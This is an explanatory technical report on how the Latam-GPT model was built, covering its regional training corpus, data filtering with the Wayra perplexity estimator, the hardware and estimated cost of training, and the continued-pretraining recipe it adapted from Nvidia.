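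About half of the tokens in Meta's training data were general knowledge, 25% were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and only 8% were multilingual text. The promoters' figures of 4% for Spanish and 2% for Portuguese therefore seem too high for Llama 3.1, since they would leave 2% for all other languages. The multilingual text amounts to 1.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and CENIA's corpus is about a quarter of that size.

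## Collecting and filtering the regional text

CENIA compiled LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 for continued pretraining, to give the model much more text about Latin America than Meta's training data for Llama contained.

### Why regional knowledge is scarce in web text

The team's case for a special corpus starts from Zipf's law, which holds roughly for any large body of text. When words are in order from most to least common, a word's frequency is about inversely proportional to its rank:

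frequency at rank r ≈ frequency of the most common word / r

If the most common word makes up 5% of a text, the tenth most common makes up about 0.5%, and the 100,000th appears about once in 2 million words. In real text, counts usually fall even faster among the rarest words.

Florez's slides apply this to the Spanish, Portuguese and English pages in Common Crawl. A few tokens dominate, while Latin American names and dialect words are in the "long tail" of rare ones, so the model has little text to learn them from.

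Zipf's law implies that any body of text has many rare words, but whether those words are Latin American depends on the mix of sources. In a library of Chilean cookbooks, "choclo" is common and "elote", a Mexican word for much the same thing, is rare. On the web as a whole, both are much rarer than "corn". Context adds that much of the data about Latin America comes from Spain or from translations of English texts, which makes local words rarer still.

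The slides' remedy is to rebalance the data. Suppose Chilean cooking takes up one token in 100,000 of Meta's training text and one in 1,000 of the new corpus. Llama would have been trained on 150 million tokens about the subject, and the new corpus would add about 300 million more, although it is only 2% of the size of Meta's text. These shares are invented to illustrate how a fairly small corpus can make a large difference on a narrow subject.

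### What the corpus contains

The 20 places on the model card are Brazil, Puerto Rico and the 18 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Haiti and the English-speaking Caribbean are missing, although the project describes its region as "Latin America and the Caribbean" and English is one of the model's three languages. Much of the English text therefore probably has little to do with the region. The subjects range from food, festivals, mythology and dialects to economics, medicine and the hard sciences.

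Florez's slides list universities, national libraries and congresses as sources. *The World* adds academic archives, news stories and oral histories on paper. *Context* mentions books, Wikipedia entries, and libraries and universities in both Latin America and Spain. According to *ILIA 2025*, the team also planned to include Python code. Soto said this was because models learn to reason better from languages with a logical structure.

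The card gives no shares by country, language or subject. AI News' *Latam GPT the free open source and collaborative AI of Latin America* (2025), a repost of Wired's interview with Soto, has the closest thing to a country breakdown. Of the 2,645,500 documents the project then had, about 685,000 came from Brazil, 385,000 from Mexico, 325,000 from Spain, 220,000 from Colombia and 210,000 from Argentina. Brazil and Mexico together supplied about 40%, less than the "bulk" that Context attributed to them. The other 16 countries shared about 820,000 documents, an average of about 51,000 each, so coverage of a small country such as Honduras may be thin. The counts date from before the final selection, so the shares in Corpus 1.0 may differ.

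### Agreements with institutions

CENIA asked institutions for text, whereas many developers scrape it, copying web pages automatically and often without asking. Its first target was 100 gigabytes, and partners supplied more than 900 in less than a year, according to *ILIA 2025*. Another 40 agreements were in preparation at that time, 16 of them already under review. Florez also presented the project to the science and technology committee of Peru's Congress in 2025 to seek data from Peruvian institutions.

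CENIA drew up rules on the privacy, ownership and use of donated text, with international legal advice. Since June 2025 a separate group under the researcher Gabriela Arriagada has worked only on ethical standards. *ILIA 2025* does not describe the terms of any individual agreement, including whether contributors could allow training but forbid republication. This matters because CENIA also promised to open the corpus to others.

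An agreement also helps only if the institution has the right to give permission. A university may hold thousands of theses whose writers own the copyright, and a newspaper archive may include articles by freelancers.

Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads Datysoc, says in *ILIA 2025* that copyright laws in the region, with exceptions such as Cuba's, have several limitations and that the legal position is uncertain. Datysoc works with a regional alliance that campaigns for copyright exceptions for education, libraries and research. Díaz says developers can reduce the legal risk by building on data that already have a free licence, such as a database that the project published in November 2024. This is probably the project's Spanish web collection, whose filtering is covered below. However, a free licence on a collection of web pages cannot grant rights that the compilers never had.

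### Personal data

The data team also anonymised the text, which means removing or changing details that could identify people. *ILIA 2025* calls the process rigorous and mentions specialists in ethics and digital rights, but doesn't give the method or an error rate.

Personal details are hard to remove from the text. Court decisions, which Brookings listed among the sources, contain names, addresses and identity numbers. A simple program can find identity numbers because they have a fixed format. Names are more difficult because the model is supposed to learn about "important figures", one of the subjects on the model card. The program has to keep the name of the poet Gabriela Mistral but remove the name of a private person in a divorce case. Some personal details probably remain in a corpus of this size.

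### Synthetic text

Synthetic text is text that a language model has written for use in training. Florez's slides list it, along with focused collection, as a way to build the training set. They do not give the amount of synthetic text or name the model that wrote it.

The slides describe 60 billion of the planned 300 billion tokens as a "High quality / QA Blend", where QA stands for questions and answers. That much question-and-answer text about Latin America is unlikely to exist already, so some of the blend may well be synthetic. If all the synthetic text is in this blend, it makes up at most a fifth of the corpus.

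Synthetic text can help cover subjects that rarely appear in the training data. If a library document mentions a local festival once, a model can generate ten questions about it, so the festival's name appears many more times. This works only if the document is included in the model's input. Without it, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, and it may add errors that the next model then learns as facts.

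### What the eight terabytes refer to

Most press reports put the training data at more than eight terabytes. The Buenos Aires Times wrote at the launch that Latam-GPT "has been trained on" that amount, and Brookings attributed all of it to more than 30 institutions. AI News gives the same amount alongside its count of 2,645,500 documents, but these figures cannot all describe the same text.

García's rate of four characters per token is also about four bytes per token, since most letters take one byte and accented letters take two. The table uses this rate to convert the figures.

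| Published figure | Source | What it implies | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 900 gigabytes; about 200 billion tokens | *ILIA 2025* | 4.5 bytes per token, so the two figures agree | Text from partners by 2025 |
| Over 8 terabytes | *ILIA 2025*, AI News | About 2 trillion tokens | Partner and web text before the final selection |
| 4.5 trillion tokens | García, in *ILIA 2025* | About 18 terabytes | A larger pool, perhaps before the removal of duplicates |
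| 2,645,500 documents | AI News | 3 megabytes each if they fill 8 terabytes, or 340 kilobytes if they fill 900 gigabytes | Documents from partners |
| Over 1 billion documents | Roa, in *ILIA 2025* | 8 kilobytes each if they fill 8 terabytes | Mostly web pages |
| About 297 billion tokens | Model card | About 1.2 terabytes | The text used in training |

The last column is inferred, and the document counts are the best evidence for it. An average document of three megabytes would be as long as about five of García's 300-page books, which is far too long. At 340 kilobytes, the average would be about half a book, which is plausible for a mixture of books, theses and parliamentary records. Eight kilobytes is a reasonable length for a web page. So the 2.6 million documents probably came from partners, and most of the eight terabytes came from the web.

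EnterpriseAM took its figure of over 2.6 million documents from the project's website, which at the time showed the work as about 60% complete. In March 2026, Rivero still gave the total as 2.6 million.

The 4.5 trillion tokens are harder to reconcile with the eight terabytes, because that would be fewer than two bytes per token. Compression could explain the small size, since it often reduces text to less than half its original size, but *ILIA 2025* describes the eight terabytes as plain text. The two figures more likely come from different stages of the work.

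LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 is therefore about 15% of what eight terabytes would hold. CENIA has not explained what happened to the rest, but the switch from training from scratch to adapting Llama is probably part of the reason. Florez estimated that training from scratch would take two trillion tokens. Adapting Llama took much less text, and before it finished collecting, the team had set a target of 300 billion tokens, about the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3. CENIA probably filtered the large collection down to a size it had the resources to train on. This would have done the model little harm if most of the discarded text was ordinary web pages, because Llama had already trained on a lot of similar text.

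The figures don't confirm vgaraujov's description of the whole corpus as "permissioned, regionally-sourced text". If all 200 billion partner tokens from 2025 had passed the filters, they would make up two-thirds of the corpus. Filtering will have removed some, and later agreements may have added more. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* makes the safer claim that a "significant portion" comes directly from the region.

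### How the team filtered web pages

According to *ILIA 2025*, the data team removed duplicates and offensive content, tried to reduce bias, and sorted documents by place of origin and subject. This sorting lets the team rebalance the corpus by taking more from one category and less from another. There is no full published account of the steps for Corpus 1.0. The best guide to them is the 2024 Spanish web collection, which the project documents in LatamGPT's *red_pajama_es_hq*.

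The raw material was RedPajama-V2, an open dataset from the American company Together AI. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* describes over 100 billion documents from 84 releases of Common Crawl, in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. CENIA's team took the Spanish part and filtered it in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B read 550,000 sample documents and graded their educational quality.
2. The team trained a much smaller model on these grades, so that it could give any document a score from 0 to 5.
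3. The small model scored the whole collection, and the team kept the documents with scores from 2.5 to 5.

Hugging Face lists the result at 129 million documents, last updated on 4 December 2024. The large model graded only a small sample because running it on the whole collection would have been much too expensive.

The team may have used this collection or the same method for Corpus 1.0. RedPajama-V2 has no Portuguese, so the Portuguese web pages must have come from another source.

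Some evidence suggests that strict filtering works. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models, cites two Brazilian adaptations of Meta's Llama 2. The one trained on educational and scientific text reportedly did better on Portuguese tests than the one trained on the full corpus, with a tenth of the data and a fifth of the computing. But filtering for educational text naturally helps with exam-style questions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about knowledge of local life.

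For Latam-GPT, such a filter could work against the project's aim. An encyclopedia article about maize will probably score higher than a forum discussion about where to buy good *humitas*, but the forum contains more Chilean Spanish. The grades also came from Llama, whose limited coverage of the region was the reason for the project. Books and records from partners may partly offset this, though they are also mostly formal.

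### Perplexity and the Wayra model

The project also built a tool that scores text by perplexity, a measure of how surprised a language model is by a text. The calculation takes the error for each token, as in the earlier example of "pino", averages it over the text and applies the exponential function:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 2%, the perplexity is about 8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is very low for a cookie notice that appears on millions of sites and very high for a badly scanned page.

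Calculating perplexity for a billion documents is slow even with a fairly small language model, so the project estimates it with a faster model called Wayra-Perplexity-Estimator, after the Quechua word for wind. Wayra is the small text classifier on the LatamGPT page and has 55.4 million parameters. The team trained it to estimate the perplexity score that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters would give a text in Spanish, Portuguese or English.

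*WayraPPL*, the abstract presenting Wayra, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the tool's ranking of documents and the larger model's, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Wayra scored 100 million documents in 0.94 days, compared with 10.3 days for the larger model, and used a quarter of the memory.

The documentation for LatamGPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M* suggests two main uses for the scores. A team can select documents by setting limits, for example by removing those with extremely high or low perplexity. It can also order documents from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning, which *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) described as "underexplored" in the pretraining of language models. Florez's slides recommend perplexity for ordering but do not mention it as a filter, so Wayra's role in selecting Corpus 1.0 is uncertain.

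*Perplexed by Perplexity* reports that selecting training text by perplexity with a 125-million-parameter model improved the results of a 3-billion-parameter model, which was 24 times as large. LatamGPT is more than 1,200 times the size of Wayra, so the finding may not carry over fully.

A transcript of rural Chilean speech may get a high perplexity score because it contains words that the Llama model rarely saw in training, and a bad scan may get the same score because it is full of errors. A strict upper limit would remove both. The team could reduce this risk by comparing each document only with others from the same country and on the same subject, or by using perplexity together with a quality score.

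Wayra also processes at most 512 tokens at a time, about one page of a book. The example code in its documentation cuts off anything longer. This may be enough for a web page, but a thesis's score would depend on its title page and acknowledgements unless the team split the document first.

### Whether the corpus includes Indigenous languages

LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 probably contains little or no text in Indigenous languages. The main evidence to the contrary is a blog post by vgaraujov, which lists the corpus's languages as "Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages". The post does not name any specific Indigenous languages and omits English, which the model card includes.

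Most of the other evidence suggests otherwise. The card lists three supported languages and mentions Indigenous peoples only as a subject, which Spanish or Portuguese texts can cover. Context listed only Spanish, Portuguese and English for the first version. According to *ILIA 2025*, the project "also aims to include" Indigenous languages, and in the same case study Díaz calls it essential to include Indigenous data, which suggests that this had not yet been done. Wayra, which the team built to sort training text, does not cover any Indigenous language.

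Some confusion about which languages Latam-GPT covers may come from CENIA's separate AI translator, which covers Rapa Nui and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people. Context reports that researchers developed the translator with the community on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), where very few people speak the local language fluently. CENIA's annual report for 2024 describes the two projects separately, but they are easy to confuse because Aspillaga led the translator project and also worked on Latam-GPT.

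The corpus almost certainly contains some Indigenous words, including place names, quotations and the many loanwords in Latin American Spanish, such as "choclo", which comes from Quechua. These may help the model explain an Indigenous word in Spanish, but they are far too few for it to learn to write in Quechua or Mapudungun.

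## The computers and the cost of training

CENIA adapted Llama on rented Amazon servers outside Chile. The supercomputing centre in northern Chile that many articles about the project describe seems to have had no part in training version 1.0. Nobody has published a measured duration or cost for the run. The model card gives no hardware, dates or processor-hours, and the technical report had not appeared when vgaraujov tested the weights in June 2026 for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. The best available figures are the planning estimates in Florez's slides, which need some correction, and the records of similar runs.

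### Tarapacá and Amazon

The University of Tarapacá is in Arica, near the border with Peru. Wired's 2025 article described its new centre as a cluster of 12 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (96 in all), and gave a projected investment of $10 million. A GPU is a processor that does many multiplications at once, and each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory.

IntelliNews reported in February 2026 that the cluster was still being installed and that the university expected to start it in the first half of the year. On 6 December 2026, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), a Chilean radio programme, interviewed the Tarapacá researcher David Laroze about "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica. Unless the interview was about a second centre, the cluster was probably still unfinished then. However, Wired wrote about the cluster in the present tense, and in March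 2026 Rivero treated the $10 million as already invested.

IntelliNews also gave a lower price of $4.5 million. That is $375,000 for each of the 12 servers, a plausible price for a server with eight H200s. The lower figure may therefore be for the machine alone and the higher one for the whole centre, including power and cooling.

AFP, IntelliNews and Access Partnership reported that the first version was developed on Amazon's cloud. Amazon had no full data-centre region in Chile at the time. According to TeleSemana's *AWS habilita en Chile una región de nube* (2026), the company opened one in November 2026, at first only for selected customers such as banks and retailers. At least part of the training ran in the United States, so the claim in Florez's slides that LatamGPT is the "first foundational model trained in Latin America" can at most be true of the team.

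CENIA has some H200s of its own. Its *Resumen ANID* (2026), a summary for Chile's national research agency, lists a Lenovo system with these processors as the equipment of FAIRR, a facility meant for researchers across the country to share. A single server of this kind is useful for experiments and for running a finished model, but the main training run would have taken more than a year on it.

### 128 or 256 processors

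Florez's slides list the hardware as "128/256 H200 GPUs" and use 128 in the time estimates. The other main source is *Efficient Pretraining of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the undated abstract of a talk by Florez for UCSP, a Peruvian university. It describes the model as "under development on a 256 GPU H200 cluster".

Neither 128 nor 256 matches the 96 processors planned for Tarapacá. Both are consistent with Amazon, which rents out H200s in servers of eight. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025), about a Brazilian family of models, describes training on one such server. Latam-GPT would have needed 16 of them for 128 processors or 32 for 256. The team most likely had access to 256 processors and based its planning calculations on 128, though it may have used different numbers of processors at different stages.

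The slides mention 256 processors a second time, next to "14 months", in the entry for a much larger model in the same comparison, so the 14 months is not LatamGPT's training time. The larger model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are the specifications of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

The date of the main run is also uncertain, but it was probably between mid-2025 and early 2026. In the second half of 2025, *ILIA 2025* reported that the team was "already testing the model", and Florez's slides, which date from February 2026 or later, include test scores. If the model under test in 2025 was only a trial version, the main run could have been closer to early 2026.

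### How many processors train one model

A 70-billion-parameter model is too large to train on one GPU, so the team had to divide both the model and the text. The slides show two methods used together.

**Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices inside each layer. The slides use a setting of 8, so each of the eight GPUs in a server holds an eighth of every large matrix. The Llama network divides evenly, with each GPU taking 8 of the 64 query heads, one of the 8 key-value heads, and 3,584 of the 28,672 numbers in the middle of the feed-forward block.

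All eight GPUs work on the same tokens at the same time. Each produces only a partial result, so they have to add their results together before the next step can begin. They do this in each layer after the attention step and after the feed-forward step, and twice more when the program works backwards through the layer to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Over 80 layers, that makes 320 exchanges.

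The speed of the links decides whether this is practical. According to the slides, GPUs in the same server exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, while those in different servers manage only 50 to 100. Suppose the eight GPUs process a text of 8,192 tokens. (CENIA has not published the length it used.) Each exchange involves 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each:

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 134 megabytes

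With the usual method of adding up the results, each GPU sends and receives a total of about 470 megabytes per exchange, or 150 gigabytes over all 320 exchanges. Moving this data takes about 0.17 seconds inside a server and 1.5 to 3 seconds between servers. The calculations take about 1.1 seconds at a realistic speed. Because each step needs the result of the one before, tensor parallelism between servers would leave the GPUs idle more than half the time.

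**Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP)** works between servers. Each server trains on different text, so the servers do not have to exchange results in the middle of a layer. FSDP saves memory by dividing the stored model among the servers instead of keeping a full copy in each. Before a server starts on a layer, it collects the missing parts from the others, and it deletes them when it has finished. Afterwards, the servers combine the adjustments they have calculated, and each GPU updates only the part of the model that it stores.

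FSDP also moves a lot of data. Each GPU works with an eighth of the model, which is 17.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It collects this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, then sends adjustments of about the same size, which makes about 53 gigabytes in total. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about 1.1 seconds. But a GPU can fetch the next layer while calculating the current one, and the amount of data does not grow with the amount of text. If each server processes four texts at once, the calculations take 4.4 seconds and the transfers still take 1.1, so FSDP can work over the slower links.

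The slides also describe pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs its own set of layers. Its disadvantage is that later groups sit idle while they wait for the first results. The slides' diagram of LatamGPT's setup does not show this method.

The diagram may be partly generic. It labels the connection between servers as InfiniBand, but Amazon uses its own network technology. Another slide shows GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than an H200 has. The division into groups of eight is still very plausible because it matches both Amazon's servers and the number of key-value heads.

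### How much memory training needs

Training takes about eight times as much memory as the 140 gigabytes of the finished weights, because the program has to store several numbers for each parameter:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight used in the calculations | 2 |
| Gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight) | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 |
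| Running average of their squares | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

This is the usual recipe with Adam, the most common method for adjusting the weights. CENIA has not published its own settings. The precise copy is necessary because each adjustment is tiny, and a two-byte number would often round it away. For the whole model the total is

70.6 billion × 16 bytes = 1.13 terabytes

The stored numbers alone would fill a server with eight H200s, which has 1.128 terabytes of memory. The program also needs space for the intermediate results of each layer, so this recipe needs at least two servers. Divided among 128 GPUs, the stored numbers take up 8.8 gigabytes on each and leave more than 130 gigabytes for intermediate results.

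The Brazilian project adjusted all the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model on one server. It worked in a two-byte format, and if it stored everything in that format, it would have needed only about half as much memory.

Florez's slides give "140TB RAM (training)" for LatamGPT, which is almost certainly a mistake. That would be 2,000 bytes per parameter and would fill nearly 1,000 H200s, while 256 H200s have 36 terabytes in total. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote the wrong unit for 140 gigabytes, the size of the weights alone, and labeled it as training memory.

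### How long the run took

The slides estimate that 128 H200s would need 6 days for the continued pretraining, a total of 126 million PFLOP. The time depends on the amount of work and the speed of the processors:

time = total operations / (number of GPUs × operations per second of each GPU)

To finish training in 6 days, each GPU would have to carry out about 1,900 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion for the H200 with two-byte numbers, but a footnote marks this figure "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips half of the weights, which must be zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses all the weights, so the maximum is about 990 trillion.

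The estimate seems to use the higher figure, 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the continued pretraining takes 5.8 days and the slides' alternative of training from scratch takes 38.4, which round up to the 6 and 39 days in the slides. The estimate therefore uses a peak twice as high as the one that applies, and it also assumes that the processors run at that peak all the time.

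In practice, processors never reach their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called utilization. *Tucano 2 Cool* reports 144 trillion operations per second on each of 256 A100s, an older Nvidia processor with a peak of 312 trillion, which is a utilization of 46%. That run trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which is easier to divide among processors than a larger one. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At 40%, Latam-GPT's run would take about 29 days on 128 H200s, or 14 days on 256.

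A project with almost the same task gives a similar result. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) describes further training of an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama on American financial filings, also on Amazon's cloud, and estimates 31 days for about 71 billion tokens. It describes the cluster as four nodes with 32 H100s each, but Amazon's H100 servers have eight, so 32 was probably the total. That would put utilization at 35%, which is more plausible than the 9% implied by 128 processors. The comparison is fairly direct because the H100 has the same peak speed as the H200, though less memory. At the same speed per processor, 128 processors would need 33 days for 300 billion tokens.

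Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 70B suggest a longer run. Meta reported 7 million H100-hours for the original training, which required 50 times as much computation as CENIA's. At the same rate, CENIA's training would have taken 140,000 H100-hours, or about 46 days on 128 processors.

| Basis of the estimate | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Days on 128 GPUs | Days on 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
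| Florez's slides | 1,900 | 6 | 3 |
| 40% utilization | 396 | 29 | 14 |
| *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct* | 350 | 33 | 16 |
| Meta's hours for Llama 3.1 70B | 250 | 46 | 23 |

The slides' entry for DeepSeek-V3 also implies about 350 trillion operations per second, which is realistic, but the comparison uses an impossible speed for the other model.

CENIA could have shortened the run by calculating with one-byte numbers, which doubles the processors' peak speed. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, assumes one-byte calculation on the H100 and a utilization of 55%. On those assumptions, 128 processors would finish in about 10 days. But one-byte training is harder to keep stable, and there is no sign that CENIA used it.

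The most reasonable estimate for one pass through the corpus is therefore two to three weeks on 256 processors, or four to seven weeks on 128. This excludes crashes, trial runs and the later fine-tuning. Even the longer times are short compared with the project's delays, so the training computation itself was probably not their main cause.

### What the training cost and who paid

The published amounts range from $360,000 to nearly $3 million, and they cover different things.

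| Amount | Source | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | Florez's slides | Estimated computing for one pass of continued pretraining |
| About $550,000 | AFP, Marca Chile, IntelliNews | Money set aside for the project by CENIA and CAF |
| $2 million | *Chile Breaks the AI Language Barrier with Launch of Latam-GPT* (2026) | Credits from Amazon for use of its cloud |
| Close to $3 million | *ILIA 2025* | All resources, probably including salaries |

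The $360,000 cost does not fit the 6-day training time in the same slides. Running 128 processors for 6 days uses about 18,400 processor-hours, which would cost almost $20 each. At 40% utilization, training would take about 88,000 processor-hours, at a more believable price of about $4 each.

A simpler explanation for the figure may be that Florez doubled the number of processors when estimating the cost but did not halve the time. The slides put training from scratch at $1.2 million for 39 days on 128 processors, or about $10 per processor-hour. At that price, $360,000 pays for about 6 days on 256 processors. This error would also explain why the estimated cost of adapting Llama is 30% of the cost of training from scratch when the work is only 15%. If $10 was the actual price, a run of realistic length would have cost about $880,000, more than the whole reported budget.

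Sources disagree about who provided most of the $550,000. Marca Chile and AFP say CAF did. Rivero reports about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, which would make CENIA the larger contributor. Only Rivero gives a breakdown, and his figures add up to the reported total.

This money probably did not pay for everything. If $360,000 of it had gone to Amazon, only $190,000 would have been left for more than two years of work by dozens of specialists, including collecting the corpus, fine-tuning and testing. Either the computing was largely free or other budgets paid the staff, and probably both.

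The evidence for the $2 million in donated credits is weak, though such a donation would explain a lot. The figure comes from one unsigned article on an AI news site, which also repeats the outdated figure of 50 billion parameters. The amount is plausible, since at $10 per hour it would pay for 200,000 processor-hours, enough for the main run and many experiments. Amazon was also one of the presenters at the launch, which suggests it was more than an ordinary supplier.

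The figure of nearly $3 million in *ILIA 2025* is older than the reports of $550,000, so later spending does not explain the difference. The index describes the money as mainly CENIA's own, with contributions from CAF and others. Salaries at CENIA were probably the largest item. Adding Amazon's supposed $2 million to the $550,000 gives $2.55 million, which is also close to $3 million, but then most of the money would not have been CENIA's. The $3 million figure is probably a better guide to the full cost of the project than AFP's "mere $550,000".

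Microsoft's contribution came too late for version 1.0. TeleSemana reported that it is $250,000 in cloud credits, which CENIA can use until February 2027. At $4 to $10 per processor-hour, the credits buy 25,000 to 62,000 hours, fewer than it would take to repeat the continued pretraining once at 40% utilization.

### Chile's share of the region's processors

Chile has 2.1% of Latin America's GPUs, according to the 2026 regional AI index, as reported in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026). The country has about 3% of the region's population, so it has fewer GPUs per person than the regional average. Chile ranked first overall in the index for the fourth time, with 71.4 points, but the index lists the shortage of GPUs as one of the country's main weaknesses.

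The Tarapacá cluster would be much more practical for continued pretraining than for training large models from scratch. At 40% utilization, its 96 processors could repeat Latam-GPT's continued pretraining in about 38 days. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, as in Florez's comparison, would take more than eight months, and matching the original training of Llama 3.1 70B would take more than five years.

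A separate AI computing centre is also planned. Inria Chile, the local branch of a French computing institute, says the centre's consortium includes CENIA and the universities of Chile and Tarapacá. It gives the state funding as "$7 billion", but in Chile the dollar sign also stands for pesos, and 7 billion pesos are about US$7 million to US$8 million. Amazon's new cloud region in Chile will not immediately meet the need for AI computing either. It opened with general computing and storage, and the company plans to add its main AI services during the first year after the full launch.

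## Continued pretraining, forgetting and instruction tuning

The main training run adjusted Llama's 70.6 billion weights to make the model better at predicting Latin American text. Those weights also hold what Llama had learned from Meta's data, such as English grammar, algebra and Python. CENIA's team found in its own tests that the model could lose much of this knowledge, and made several training choices to try to limit the forgetting.

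### Why new training weakens old abilities

For each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient. This shows, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the prediction error. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. Developers choose it before the run and usually lower it as training goes on.

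The gradient depends only on the text in the batch, so a batch of Chilean recipes provides no measure of how the update affects the model's algebra. But recipes and algebra share weights, so an adjustment that makes "pino" more probable after "lleva" also slightly alters the calculations for an equation. Over many thousands of batches with little algebra in them, these side effects add up uncorrected, and researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

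A toy model with one weight, w, shows the trade-off. Suppose the error on the old text is (w − 1)² and the error on the new text is (w − 2)². The original training left w at 1, which is perfect for the old text. Ten steps of training on the new text alone then have these results:

| Learning rate | w after ten steps | Error on new text (1.00 at the start) | Error on old text (0 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
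| 0.005 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a high learning rate, the model learns more of the new text and forgets more of the old. The first part of the learning causes almost no forgetting, because a finished model is near the lowest point of the error curve for its old data, where the curve is nearly flat. As the weights move further, the error on the old data grows with the square of their distance from that point. A real network has billions of weights, and many combinations of them work for both kinds of text, so the trade-off is milder than in the toy model.

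Replay mixes text like the original training data into the new text, which changes the training objective. If a fifth of the text in the toy model is old, w settles at 1.8 instead of 2. This reduces the error on the old text from 1 to 0.64, while the error on the new text is only 0.04.

### The two-phase recipe

Florez's slides divide the planned 300 billion tokens into two phases. The model trains first on 240 billion tokens of a "general blend" and then on the 60-billion-token blend of higher-quality text and question-and-answer examples. The learning rate starts high and falls to zero along a cosine curve:

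rate after t steps = ½ × starting rate × (1 + cos(πt / T))

T is the total number of steps. The learning rate falls slowly at the start and end and fastest in the middle. It reaches half its starting value at the halfway point and about a tenth of that starting value after 80% of the steps. The schedule has no warmup, an initial period in many training runs when the rate rises gradually from near zero.

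Most of this recipe comes from Nvidia, and Florez's motto "Reuse, do not re-train" nearly matches the title of the company's paper, *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) took a 15-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens and looked for the best way to improve it with 300 billion more. They averaged its accuracy on four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics), HellaSwag (common sense), HumanEval (programming in Python) and MGSM (school mathematics problems, here in Spanish, Japanese and Thai).

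| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9 |
| 300 billion more tokens of the original mixture | 51.5 |
| The same, with question-and-answer examples added for the last 50 billion | 54.3 |
| Better choice of sources in both phases | 55.4 |
| Final learning rate at 1% of the starting rate instead of zero | 55.7 |
| Switch to the second blend when the rate has fallen to a fifth | 56.1 |

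Including the question-and-answer examples in the mixture from the start gave an average of 53.4%, about a point lower than adding them only at the end. Parmar and colleagues had expected new kinds of text to be less disruptive late in the run, when the learning rate is low. They also tried three forms of warmup, and each lowered the average by half a point to a point.

In a slide presentation, Florez credits continued pretraining with a gain of "9%-16%" in average accuracy on tests like MMLU and HellaSwag. Both numbers match Nvidia's results and are not gains measured on LatamGPT. The 9% is the gain of the final recipe over continuing with the original mixture, and the 16% is the gain of a longer, trillion-token run over the original model. These are relative gains, equivalent to 4.6 and 7.9 percentage points. About three-quarters of the rise in average accuracy from 48.9% to 56.1% came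 from MGSM, where accuracy went from 24.9% to 46.1%. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 4.5 points.

### How well Nvidia's recipe fits Latam-GPT

Nvidia faced little risk of forgetting because its run was close to pure replay. Apart from 2.8 billion tokens of question-and-answer examples, all the text in its 300 billion tokens came from the model's original training set. CENIA wanted to add text that Llama had not seen, and it could only approximate the original mixture with public text because it had no access to Meta's training data. Parmar and colleagues caution that their results are "likely to not extrapolate well" to very different settings, and they did not study adding new knowledge.

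The starting learning rate also doesn't fit Nvidia's advice, which is to begin at the rate where the original training ended. For Nvidia's own model, that was 0.000045, a tenth of the highest rate. Florez's slides give the highest rate in Llama's original training as 0.00015. According to Meta's paper on Llama 3, the rate for the largest model in the family fell to 1% of its peak before a last drop to zero. If Meta treated the 70-billion-parameter model the same way, CENIA would have to start at about 0.0000015 to follow Nvidia's rule. The "high initial" rate described in the slides would depart from that rule and make the lack of warmup riskier, because the weights would change sharply from the first step.

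CENIA planned to switch between data blends slightly later than Nvidia would have. On Nvidia's curve, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its starting value after about 71% of the run, which would leave 87 billion tokens for the second phase. CENIA's plan leaves 60 billion, a fifth of the total. If the learning rate follows a single smooth curve, it will have fallen to about a tenth of its starting value by then. Nvidia's model averaged 55.0% with a switch at that point, compared with 56.1% for a switch at a fifth. The later switch is unlikely to matter much, because Nvidia's model averaged 55.7% when the switch came later still, at 250 billion tokens, so differences of a point may be mostly chance.

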